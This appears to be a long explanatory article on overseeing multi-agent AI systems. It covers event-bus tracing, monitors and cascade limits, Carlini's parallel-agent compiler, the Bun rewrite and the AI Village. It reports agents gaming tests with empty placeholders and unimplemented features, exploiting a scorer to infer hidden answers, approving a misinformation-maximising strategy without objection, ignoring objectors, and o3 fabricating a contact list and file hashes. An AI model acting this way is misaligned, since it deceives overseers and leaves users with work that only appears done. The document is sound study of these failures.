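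Single agents refused more often, but that accounts for only about 22% of the gap on the consultancy tasks. Shen and colleagues still found the rest when they compared only proposals that engaged with the request. A language model produced the main scores, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which came from teams. These raters gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

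Dividing the work seems to have made behaviour worse partly because constraints were dropped as tasks were passed down. One software task was to build a news recommender that would attract at least five million views while keeping misinformation below 5%. Single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, but teams almost always left these out. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, just did their assigned work.

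Raising a concern often didn't help. Other agents ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the agents that had objected, so the final author was less likely to hear from the objectors. Formal review also failed in one run of the news task, when a coding agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer's presence may even make agents less careful, because each can assume that ethics is someone else's job. Claudius's remark about CEO approval is a small example of this.

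A clearer chain of command didn't solve the problem. Across 90 versions of the consultancy, organisational structure made little difference, and hierarchies scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. Dividing the work may not help either. In an informal test described in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a team gradually formed a false picture of its situation, while a single agent in the same scenario did not.

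The choice of model mattered far more than the structure. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and nearly vanished on a task about treating sepsis in intensive care, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no overall gap with GPT-4.1, whose single agents already scored low. Better training can therefore remove much of the problem, but a developer can't assume it has done so for a particular task without testing the team.

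### Checks from outside the chain of command

These results are a reason not to rely on a controller as the only overseer. They don't show that AI review is useless, and several changes could make it more independent.

The reviewer should reach its own verdict from the original evidence before it sees what other agents concluded. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding agents' answers from one another during the first round of a vote, so that they don't anchor on the first answer. In the shop, a refund checker could read the customer's messages and the purchase record before seeing what Claudius and Cash had concluded. It should also have no revenue target. Cash had to both push for sales and police them, and few companies would give both jobs to the same person.

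Using different models for different roles should reduce shared blind spots, if the reviewer is capable enough. Reid and colleagues advise developers to check which agents share a base model, training data or prompts, especially when one of them evaluates the others. They also warn that a mixture of models can limit a spreading error without preventing it.

Somebody also has to compare the final result with the user's original request, because the result may be wrong even if each worker did its own part correctly. On the news task, such a check could have caught a recommender that broke the 5% limit. The bank's request was itself the problem, so the checker there would also need the rules of conduct and the authority to reject the whole proposal. A review step alone is unlikely to be enough, since Shen and colleagues found that basic review-based fixes did not close the gap.

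Some decisions are better left to fixed rules and people. A payment program could block any refund above $50 unless a person consented, and friendly conversation could not override the limit. Cash could still recommend a $200 refund, but the shop would not pay it until someone had read the customer's original message and approved the refund.

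## A security-alert pipeline in which agents react to events

Agents on a message bus have no manager like the one in Project Vend, so each reacts to events without asking for approval. Anthropic's 2026 guide to coordination patterns illustrates this with a security operations system, which sorts through a company's security alerts and responds to attacks. The system is an example design, not a reported deployment, so it can show how failures would arise but not how common they are.

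### One alert and five agents

In Anthropic's design, a triage agent classifies each alert by severity and type. Serious network alerts go to a network investigation agent, and alerts about passwords and logins go to an identity analysis agent. Either investigator can send an "enrichment request" to a context-gathering agent for background information. A response coordination agent receives the findings and decides what to do.

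Suppose a server in a company's finance department starts sending large amounts of data to an unfamiliar address at 2 a.m. Anthropic doesn't name the individual events, so the names below are illustrative. The identity agent's subscriptions to events about suspicious and isolated servers are also illustrative.

| Event | Published by | Agents that react |
|---|---|---|
| "Alert raised" | Firewall | Triage |
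| "Network alert, high severity" | Triage | Network investigation |
| "Context requested": who owns the address? | Network investigation | Context gathering |
| "Context supplied": owner unknown | Context gathering | Network investigation |
| "Suspicious transfer" | Network investigation | Response coordination, identity analysis |
| "Server isolated" | Response coordination | Identity analysis |
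| "Account compromised" | Identity analysis | Response coordination |

When the identity agent receives "suspicious transfer", it finds nothing unusual and publishes nothing. When it receives "server isolated", it sees a burst of failed logins and concludes that somebody has stolen an account.

The router keeps a list of which agents subscribe to which event types, and puts a copy of each new event in the queue of every agent subscribed to its type. The software around each subscribing agent takes the event from the queue, adds it to the model's context and starts the agent's loop. The publisher gets no reply and needs no information about which agents received the event.

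An orchestrator could handle this alert too, but its builder can't predict which alerts will arrive or where each investigation will lead. Anthropic suggests a bus when an orchestrator's conditional logic keeps growing to cover new cases. If phishing becomes a problem, a team can write a phishing agent and subscribe it to the relevant alerts without changing the other agents. *A Case for Microservices Orchestration Using Workflow Engines* (2022), a paper about conventional software, mentions the further advantage that when one service fails, those that don't depend on it can keep running.

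*Event Collaboration* (Fowler, 2006) points out a drawback of that resilience: a component that has lost its connection keeps working with information that may be out of date. A response agent that missed an event about a change of network addresses could isolate the wrong server. In some situations it would be safer for the agent to stop working.

### A workflow that is in no program

As in any loose choreography, nothing in the system sets out the whole workflow shown in the table above. Different teams may even have written the agents' instructions and set up the subscriptions that connect them.

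Fowler described this problem in conventional software two decades ago. One developer knows that event A leads to B, and another knows that B leads to C, but neither may notice that A now leads to C. In Fowler's example, a hospital's scheduling system postpones an operation whenever a pre-operative test raises a concern. A separate system releases the operating room whenever an operation is postponed. Both rules are sensible. But if a clinician reviews the test a few minutes later and decides to go ahead, another operation may already have taken the room, and the patient will have prepared and fasted for nothing.

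In *What Do You Mean by “Event-Driven”?* (2017), Fowler returned to the problem and observed that a flow running across several event notifications is not explicit in any program text. The 2022 paper on workflow engines describes such flows as "embedded" in the code of many services and says this makes maintenance difficult. It proposes moving the flow into a workflow engine, a program that runs the steps and preserves their state through failures. That would make the system orchestrated again.

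Fowler's milder suggestion was a tool that reads the components' own configuration and draws a graph of possible event chains. This would help with agents too, but less, because the identity agent decides whether to publish an event about some failed logins, whereas the hospital's scheduling program always postpones the operation when it receives a warning. The graph can show the routes an alert could take, but finding out which one it took requires the record of a run.

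### Two explanations from the same logs

The next morning, a security manager wants to know why the system cut off the finance server. Each agent has logged the events it published, with times from its own clock.

| Agent's log | Time on its clock | Event published | Event ID | Parent ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 02:00:05 | Network alert | 4f | 7b |
| Network investigation | 02:00:20 | Context requested | a1 | 4f |
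| Context gathering | 02:00:50 | Context supplied | 9c | a1 |
| Network investigation | 02:01:30 | Suspicious transfer | 27 | 9c |
| Identity analysis | 02:02:10 | Account compromised | d8 | 63 |
| Response coordination | 02:02:30 | Server isolated | 63 | 27 |

Without the last two columns, the logs allow two explanations. In the first, the identity agent reacts to the suspicious transfer and finds a stolen account, and the response agent isolates the server because of that finding. This fits the logged times, because "account compromised" comes 20 seconds before "server isolated". In the second, the response agent isolates the server because of the transfer alone, and the identity agent notices the failed logins afterwards. This also fits the logged times if the identity agent's clock is a minute slow. If the second explanation is right, the account may not have been stolen, and the failed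 logins may only be the server's backup program trying to reconnect.

Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), showed how to reason about order without relying on clocks. Event *a* "happened before" event *b* if at least one of these conditions holds:

- both occurred in the same process, and *a* came first;
- *a* was the sending of a message, and *b* was its receipt;
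- a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, which means that neither can have influenced the other. Some pairs of events therefore have no order, and a log that lists all events in a single sequence gives those pairs an order they didn't have.

To use this relation, the manager needs a record of which message led to which. A trace identifier, copied from the first event to every later one in the cascade, picks out this alert's events, as the request number did in the refund example. The trace identifier alone can't settle which of the two explanations is right, because both involve the same events. Each event therefore also needs the identifier of its parent, the event that triggered it. Trace Context, a W3C standard, carries a trace identifier and a parent identifier together.

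In the table, the parent of "server isolated" is 27, the suspicious transfer, and the parent of "account compromised" is 63, the isolation, so the second explanation is correct. The manager can also tell that the identity agent's clock is more than 20 seconds behind the response agent's, because an effect can't come before its cause.

Lamport's logical clocks are simpler. Each agent keeps a counter, raises it between events and attaches its value to every message. An agent that receives a message raises its own counter above the attached value. If "server isolated" carries the number 12, the identity agent has to number its later finding 13 or higher. This would rule out the first explanation, in which the finding would have the lower number. It wouldn't prove the second, because concurrent events also get different numbers. Collecting all the events in one place and sorting them by arrival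 doesn't work either. In Lamport's example, a process sends a request to a central scheduler and then a message to a second process, whose own request reaches the scheduler first.

Parent identifiers also miss causal links that run outside the system. In Lamport's paper, a person issues a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who issues another request elsewhere. The system can't determine which request came first, because the call took place outside it. The link between the isolated server and the failed logins is also outside the system, because the backup program isn't on the bus. The manager can see from the trace when the identity agent looked, but someone still has to check where the logins came from.

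The parent identifier also records only the event that started the agent's loop. If the identity agent has already handled 40 alerts that night, an earlier one may still be in its context and may have made it more likely to treat the current one as suspicious. To check, a reviewer needs the text the model was working from.

### Events that disappear

The manager had something to investigate because the server had been isolated. If the triage agent had classified the alert as medium severity, and no investigator subscribed to medium network alerts, no agent would have acted on it. The same is true of the silent failures that Anthropic warns about, in which the router drops the event or sends it to the wrong queue. The triage agent's log would record a successful classification, and the network agent's log would look the same as on a night with no alerts.

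The alert needs five deliveries to get from the firewall to the response agent, so small error rates add up. If each delivery succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). About 49 of every 1,000 alerts would stall without an error message.

A builder can use a language model as the router, which helps with alerts that don't fit any category. Anthropic warns that such routers have failure modes of their own. For the few types of alert that always need attention, a fixed rule is probably better, because a developer can test it exhaustively.

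The pipeline needs a deadline because only elapsed time can reveal that an event is missing. Lamport notes that without physical time, a failed process looks just like one that is pausing, and users realise that a system has crashed only because they have waited too long. A separate program could record every "alert raised" event and page a person if no "case closed" event with the same trace identifier appears within 15 minutes. The firewall should also report its own count of alerts, so that a mismatch with the program's count would reveal any that never reached the program.

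Fowler suggests adding events for accepting and finishing a task, since a component that needs something done has to know that another will act. With these events, the deadline program can distinguish an alert that no agent accepted from one that an agent accepted and then abandoned. Staff can also publish a harmless test alert every hour and check that it reaches the response agent.

If an event seems lost and is sent again, the agent may receive it twice, because sometimes only the acknowledgement went missing. This does no harm if the agent isolates a server, but an agent that issues refunds could pay a customer twice. The software should record the identifiers of events it has handled and ignore repeats.

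Research on strict choreographies offers some help. *Accompanist* (2026), a paper on running choreographic programs reliably, credits Graversen and colleagues with a method for recovering from dropped messages. But it argues that no choreographic language yet meets all the requirements of real service-based applications.

### The arithmetic of reactive loops

A bus can also carry too many events. Suppose the response agent locks the compromised account and publishes "account locked". The identity agent then rechecks the account, finds more failed logins caused by the lock, and publishes "account compromised" again. Each agent is following its instructions, and the two could repeat this exchange for hours.

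Let R be the average number of further events that each event triggers. One alert leads to R events in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original alert, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With R at 0.5, one alert leads to two events in total. The total rises to five at 0.8, ten at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit. With R at 1.2, an alert leads to about 225 events within 20 rounds and about 55,000 within 50 rounds, which take 25 minutes if each round takes 30 seconds.

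This matters most when a team adds an agent. Suppose R is 0.8 and a new agent reacts to a quarter of all events by publishing one of its own. R rises to 1.05, and a system that used to settle after about five events may now never settle. This can happen even if the team hasn't changed any existing agent and the new one has passed every test. A main attraction of the bus is that agents are easy to add, but this also makes it easy to destabilize the system.

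Operators can estimate R from their traces by rearranging the formula. If the average alert produces N events in total, R is about 1 − 1/N. In the example, N is seven, so R is about 0.86. This estimate works only for cascades that have ended, so operators should count unfinished ones separately.

The overall average, R, can also be low when the pipeline contains a loop. "Account locked" and "account compromised" may trigger each other every time, while most alerts never involve a locked account. A more exact test measures how many events of each type are triggered, on average, by each type of event. These numbers form a matrix, and cascades die out on average if its largest eigenvalue is below 1. For the two account events alone, the eigenvalue is exactly 1. The test assumes that the averages stay constant, but they may not with a language model, since an agent with a context full of alarming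 findings could well publish more of them.

### Limits on a cascade

Since nobody can be sure that R will stay below 1, the system needs limits that hold whatever its value.

An event budget caps the number of events that one alert can cause. The router is a convenient place to enforce the budget because every event passes through it and it can count events by trace identifier. Like a cap on subagents, the budget has to cover the whole run, because a limit of ten steps per chain still allows 2,047 events if every event triggers two others.

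When the budget runs out, the case should go to a person. If the router discarded the remaining events, an attacker could set off a flood of minor alerts on a server, use up its budget and then break in unnoticed. Operators can also watch for alerts that have used half their budget and look into them before the cut-off.

Expiry gives each event a time after which agents must ignore it. An order to isolate a server that was right at 2 a.m. may be harmful if an agent carries it out at 9 a.m., when staff have fixed the problem and the finance department is working. Expiry also makes it safer to restart the system after a halt, because the queues may still contain old orders. However, no agent handles an expired event, so the router should report it.

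The termination rule defines when a case is over. One of Anthropic's stopping conditions for shared state, a set number of cycles without new findings, would also suit the pipeline if the software determines which findings are new. The software should compare fixed fields, such as the account name and the type of finding, because a language model can describe the same stolen account in many ways. Once a case is closed, the router can reject further events with that trace identifier and send any late findings to a person.

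### Central and distributed monitors

A monitor is software that checks events against a rule as they occur. An overseer can have a central monitor even without a controller, because the monitor can subscribe to every event on the bus. The alternative is to spread the monitoring across the system.

Colombo and Falcone, in *Organising LTL Monitors over Distributed Systems with a Global Clock*, compared three arrangements in 2014. Their rules use linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about the order of events. For the security pipeline, one rule might be

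(not isolated) U approved

where U means "until". The server must stay connected until a person approves its isolation. At any moment, the monitor's verdict is true, false or not yet known.

Suppose one component can observe the isolation and another can observe the approval. In the orchestrated arrangement, both report to a central monitor. In the choreographed one, the monitors form a tree, and the approval component evaluates its part of the rule and sends only the verdict to a monitor at the other component. In the third, migration, each component checks what it can of the rule, rewrites the rule to show what remains and sends it on.

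Colombo and Falcone tested the arrangements on randomly generated rules and event histories, and found that which one needed the least communication depended on the rule. For fairly short rules whose related facts were mostly on the same component, the choreographed monitors needed an average of 2.7 messages and the central monitor 28.5. For the longest rules, with the facts scattered at random, the choreographed monitors needed about 4,137 messages and the central monitor 653. Nearly two thirds of the choreographed messages were sent only to set up parts of the monitoring tree again. Migration needed few messages, but they were large, and their total size grew 16-fold when the number of components rose from three to nine.

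A central monitor also reaches its verdict at least as quickly as a tree, where results have to pass through several levels. The experiments showed no delay for either, because Colombo and Falcone let the monitors finish exchanging messages before the system took its next step. A live security system can't wait like that, and Colombo and Falcone conjecture that without the wait, the worst delay would depend on the depth of the tree.

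The main argument for distributing the monitors is privacy. A central monitor has access to everything, so an attacker who breaks into it does too. This is a serious drawback in a security system, or when the agents belong to different companies.

All of this assumes a global clock. Colombo and Falcone acknowledge that without one, the events have no single order, so their proof that the distributed monitors reach the correct verdict no longer holds. The five agents in the example have no global clock, so a monitor for them should use parent identifiers to order events where it can, and report "not yet known" when two events are concurrent.

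On an event bus, a central monitor is probably the better starting point, since the router already handles every event and adding a subscriber takes little extra work. But the monitor misses any event the router drops, and it may detect that a server was isolated without approval only after the server has gone offline. The program that controls the firewall should therefore check for approval itself and reject any isolation order without it.

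### Tracing standards in 2026

These controls depend on every agent recording its work in a compatible way. The main effort to standardise this is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation that points to its parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. A span can also carry the agent's identifier, name and version, and a conversation identifier.

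AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, explains that a reviewer can use such spans to reconstruct a run as a tree. A tree fits orchestration well because each subagent has one lead, but it is less suited to a bus, where an action can have several causes. If the response agent waits for both a network finding and an identity finding before it acts, its action has two causes, but a span can have only one parent. OpenTelemetry's general format allows extra links for such cases, but the developer has to add them.

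The conventions are unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still with the status "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. The project has since added spans for planning and whole workflows. The conventions also cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, so a trace can continue from an agent into the tool it calls.

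Even with a standard, developers have to add tracing to each new agent framework. In November 2026, OpenTelemetry described the steps as finding suitable places to attach the recording code, matching the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. If one agent on a bus fails to copy the trace identifier, the record splits in two. The surrounding software should do the copying, since a language model might leave the identifier out or get it wrong.

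By default, the conventions leave out the messages an agent receives and its instructions. Operators have to opt in to recording them. Wang considers this sensible because prompts and outputs often contain personal or business data. For the finance server, however, the manager would see in a default trace that the identity agent had run and which tools it had used, but not which failed logins it had read. A company that wants to investigate such decisions has to choose in advance what to keep, for how long and who may see it.

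Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agents on the Kubernetes computing platform, proposes using Trace Context for the trace and a companion standard, W3C Baggage, for the identifier of the user who delegated authority. Even the last event in a long cascade could then identify the user the agents were acting for. Outshift, Cisco's incubator, uses baggage to pass a session identifier between agents, but lists baggage size, added latency and security as possible problems. An agent shouldn't treat a user identifier in the baggage as proof of permission, because any earlier agent could have changed it.

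Even a complete trace may not explain a decision. According to an abstract for a talk at the Observability Summit (2026), the conventions capture what a model processed but not why an agent chose a particular tool. The talk presents an extension that records the agent's confidence in its choice, but that score is also a model output and can be wrong. If the identity agent had reported 95% confidence that the account was stolen, the manager would still have had to find out whether the backup program caused the failed logins.

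## Sixteen agents writing a compiler without a controller

The security pipeline depends on a router, but agents can also coordinate through shared files alone. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried this in February 2026 with 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. He asked them to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. He wanted it to build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

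Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* calls this arrangement an "agent team". Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns, published two months later, uses that name for a design in which a coordinator assigns the work. Carlini used no orchestrating agent and gave the agents no way to message each other, so the experiment is closer to what the guide calls "shared state".

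### How an agent claims a task

Each agent works in its own container, an isolated environment on a computer. A short script runs Claude Code sessions one after another, indefinitely, with the same standing prompt. The prompt describes the goal and tells the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result is perfect. The agent usually picks the most obvious next problem.

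The code is in a shared repository managed by git, a version-control system that stores a project as a series of commits. A commit is a set of changes with an author, a time and a pointer to the version it builds on. Agents edit their own copies and push their commits to the shared one. To claim a task, an agent adds a text file to a folder called `current_tasks`, for example `parse_if_statement.txt`, and pushes it. By default, git accepts a push only if it builds on the latest shared version, so only one of two competing claims can get in first:

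| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Latest shared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies version 100 | Copies version 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Writes the lock file | Writes a lock file with the same name | 100 |
| 3 | Pushes, and git accepts | | 101, with A's lock |
| 4 | | Pushes, and git refuses because B's copy lacks version 101 | 101 |
| 5 | Starts work | Fetches version 101, finds A's lock and picks another task | 101 |

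When agent A finishes, it fetches the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, pushes the result and removes the lock. Merge conflicts were frequent, for example when two agents changed the same lines, but Carlini found that Claude could resolve them. After the agent removes the lock, the script starts a new session in a fresh container. The new session has no memory of the last one, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the project's status in the repository. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches there too.

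A lock protects only a file name, so two agents can claim the same bug under different names. If two agents' lock files have the same name and identical text, git merges them without reporting a conflict. Each lock should therefore at least contain its owner's name. Trouble with locks was one reason the makers of the code editor Cursor added planner agents to a similar system.

Carlini did divide some of the work in advance. He assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and others to work on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of its output, the overall design and the documentation.

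### What $20,000 bought

Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions at a total cost of just under $20,000. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The agents' compiler produced less efficient code than GCC, a long-established compiler, does with all its optimisations turned off. New features and fixes often broke existing features. To start up on x86 processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced a version of more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step, which Carlini describes as cheating.

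Anthropic's project page, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, describes a more complete version that has built over 150 additional projects. But the page's only human-written paragraph advises against using the code because nobody has validated its correctness.

### One bug and 16 fixes

Early on, the work was easy to share because hundreds of separate tests were failing and each agent could take a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program. The Linux kernel couldn't be divided this way. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

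Carlini doesn't explain why the locks failed to prevent this. They probably couldn't have helped much. A lock keeps an agent away from a task that another agent has taken, but here the first bug hid all the later ones, so there was no other task to take until somebody fixed it.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the program recompiled some of them with GCC and tried again, to narrow down the fault. With one faulty file among 1,000, halving the selection each time would find it in about ten builds.

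The random selection also let the agents fix different bugs in parallel. Suppose 20 files expose bugs, and each agent tests a random 5% of all files. On average, an agent's selection contains one of the 20, and two agents share a faulty file only about 5% of the time. Some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked separately, and finding those pairs required a further search.

This worked because a correct compiler already existed. It also needed a person to notice the problem and write the new test program. Each agent was fixing a real bug, so only somebody looking at the whole group could see the waste.

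### Control through the tests

Carlini had no lead agent to instruct and spent most of the effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. When agents began to break existing features near the end of the project, Carlini added a system that tested new commits automatically and enforced stricter rules against breaking working code.

Long printouts filled the agents' context windows, so the tests printed only a few lines and saved the details to a file. They put the word ERROR and the reason on a single line so that an agent could search for it. Agents would also spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so the agent could detect when its own change had broken something, but different agents had different samples. Sixteen independent samples of 10% would cover about 81% of the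 tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶), so somebody still has to run the full set regularly.

Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, since otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. A weak test misleads every agent that relies on it, whereas a vague instruction to one subagent in an orchestrated system may mislead only that subagent. If a test checks only that a program compiles, for example, an agent can pass it by making the compiler accept a feature of C without implementing it. The other agents look for failing tests, so they have no reason to return to that feature, and they may build more code on top of it.

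Anthropic's project page lists a similar limitation. C has a keyword, `_Atomic`, that lets parts of a program running in parallel share a variable safely. The agents' compiler accepts the keyword but treats the variable as an ordinary one. A program that depends on it will compile normally but may fail only occasionally, which makes the error hard to find. Chris Lattner, who built the Clang compiler, reviewed the project's code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He concluded that several design choices were aimed at passing tests and that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

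An overseer can influence the whole group just as quickly by improving a single test. The tests need protection for the same reason. An agent that can edit a test can pass it by weakening it, so the copy used to decide whether to accept a commit should be stored where the agents can't change it.

### What the commit history shows

The compiler's public repository contains 3,982 commits. For any line of code, a reader can find out which commit introduced it, when, and what else changed at the same time. The history also includes the locks, which show which agent was supposed to be working on what. Telling the agents apart requires each one to commit under its own name instead of a shared account.

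The pointers between commits serve the same purpose as the parent identifiers in the security pipeline, and a merge commit has one pointer for each of the two versions it combines. An overseer can also use the history to restore an earlier version, although undoing one old commit is harder if later work depends on it. Agents with enough access can rewrite git history, so the shared repository should reject rewritten history.

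The commit history doesn't show what an agent believed or why it chose one fix over another. It also omits mistakes that an agent corrected before committing. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, counted such mistakes by comparing the commits with the full session transcripts for a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote for a single developer. On 15 of 105 occasions when Claude generated code, the tests caught a real error that Claude fixed before committing, and none of these errors appears in the history.

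Eight of those errors were in the tests and four were in the program. In the other three cases, Claude had failed to update a test after a correct change. This was a single project and didn't use an agent team, but it suggests that tests written by agents need checking as much as the code does.

Even a full list of actions can be ambiguous. Claude sometimes broke the code on purpose to check that a test would fail, then restored it. In the record of test runs, this looks the same as making a mistake and fixing it, and Leith could tell them apart only by reading Claude's commentary. But that commentary isn't fully reliable. Claude's statements were 94% accurate when it reported or verified a fact, 89% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79% when it proposed a design fix. A commit message therefore records the agent's explanation of a change, which may be wrong.

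Carlini's script saved a log of each session, named after the commit the session started from. As published, the script would overwrite that log if the next session in the same folder started from the same commit. Sessions that committed nothing are the most likely to lose their logs, and they don't appear in the commit history either.

### Larger runs in 2026

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used up to 64 Claude agents at a time to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating more than 500,000 lines of Zig took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Scripted workflows assigned the work, so this was rule-based orchestration, but the agents still shared files.

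The trouble started within about two minutes, when one agent ran a git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes. Another ran the command that restores them, and then an agent ran one that discards them. Sumner banned these commands and divided the agents among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each. When the translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the workflow sorted them by component and divided them among the agents, much as failing tests had been used to divide the work in Carlini's project.

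Sumner also saw a problem with the goal affect every agent at once. Told to get all the components to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner responded by changing the reviewers' instructions. One agent wrote each piece of code, at least two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Some commit messages name the review that led to the change and the bug it avoids, so the history includes some of the missing reasons for changes.

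Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows, and checked before the merge that the tests were really running. The new version passed the whole test suite of more than a million checks on all six platforms. It still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the feature worked in debug builds and broke for users. Gergely thinks others could repeat the process if they had an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knew the code very well (*What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*).

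*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that built a C compiler with manager agents. The managers divide the work by folder, and each change needs the parent agent's approval before it enters the shared version. Over 123 hours and 1,019 agent sessions, the system produced about 220,000 lines of Rust for $44.38 in model fees, roughly 1/450 of the cost of Carlini's run. The saving can't be credited to the managers, because Huang and colleagues also used a different model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and a different specification.

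Their tests do show that repairs lasted. The compiler first handled 61 of 100 randomly generated programs correctly, then 93 after repairs, and a later version still handled all 93. The other seven also timed out under an established compiler.

### Work without a test suite

Software suits this approach because a computer can easily check much of it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI research. Nine Claude agents shared a forum and their code, with no fixed workflow. They looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on the correct answers. Two researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

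Without separate starting points, these agents also converged, soon settling on a few similar ideas and making much less progress. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction prevented this, as the random selections of files had for the compiler.

The agents also exploited the scoring. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers from the agents' containers, but agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the right answer from the change in the score. The researchers hadn't predicted any of the tricks the agents found, and patching them led to new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the team detected and disqualified these entries, and that they chose the problem because it had a single objective measure, which most alignment problems lack. The agents' most effective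 method brought no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

If 16 agents were planning a charity's fundraising campaign, lock files could still keep two of them from drafting the same page, and the version history would show who wrote it. But no quick test could establish whether the plan would raise money, so a person would have to check the work. If the agents relied on each other's writing instead, one false statement in a shared document could mislead the whole group, just as a weak test does.

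## The contact list that did not exist: agents in the AI Village

In June 2025, one false statement misled every agent in the AI Village. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run this public experiment since April of that year. The agents are models from several companies, and they pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Each has its own computer, email account and memory. They share a group chat and files, and no controller assigns their work.

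The Village had four agents at the time: o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic. They ran for two hours every weekday, and anyone watching could write to them in the chat. Their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

### Four days of searching

AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how the trouble began. o3, whose main task was to find a venue, had already made up a budget and a phone. It then told Sonnet to look up a mailing list of 93 people, which also didn't exist. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title.

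All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the contacts. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the Village's help desk. Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets. According to an AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 also reported SHA-256 hashes (fingerprints calculated from a file's contents) for files that weren't there.

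Several people repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Five days before the event, an organiser posting as Adam told them "categorically" that they were wrong to think the sign-up form had received responses that were then lost. Adam suspected that one agent had hallucinated this and that all of them had recorded it in their memories. The message appears to address the same confusion, though it doesn't mention the list. Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in to end the search, but the recap reports only that the agents finally gave up, so the message may not have been what stopped them.

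AI Digest's two accounts also differ on dates. In the recap, o3 invents the list after the agents have settled on Dolores Park in San Francisco. In the AI-written summary, the agents are already referring to the list a week before they settle on the park, which would mean the mistake lasted about ten days.

Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, puts the time spent on the search at more than eight hours per agent. At two hours a weekday, each agent had about 50 hours for the whole project, so the search took about a sixth of it. Meanwhile, real people had been signing up. Two days before the event, Opus opened the actual form and found eight responses, and 23 people eventually came.

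### How an empty file became evidence

Reid and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to the shared file system, which they say passed the belief between agents "with no message ever being sent". This can't be quite right, since their own account includes o3's request to Sonnet. But once the file existed, an agent could pick up the mistake without hearing from o3. The file's name implied that a list existed, had 93 entries and had been exported by somebody. An empty file with that name looks like a failed export, which gives an agent a reason to look for the data.

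The agents' memory then made the mistake hard to remove. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the current procedure. After every 40 actions, the software encourages an agent to write down what it wants to remember. The agent adds this to its memory and starts a new session with the updated version in its prompt. When the memory gets too long, the agent shortens it. A note such as "o3 says there is a list of 93 contacts" could easily become "find the list of 93 contacts", and the agent would start its next session assuming the list existed.

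Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outsider, describes this pattern in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Within a session, agents often notice that something doesn't match and check their action logs, but after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left.

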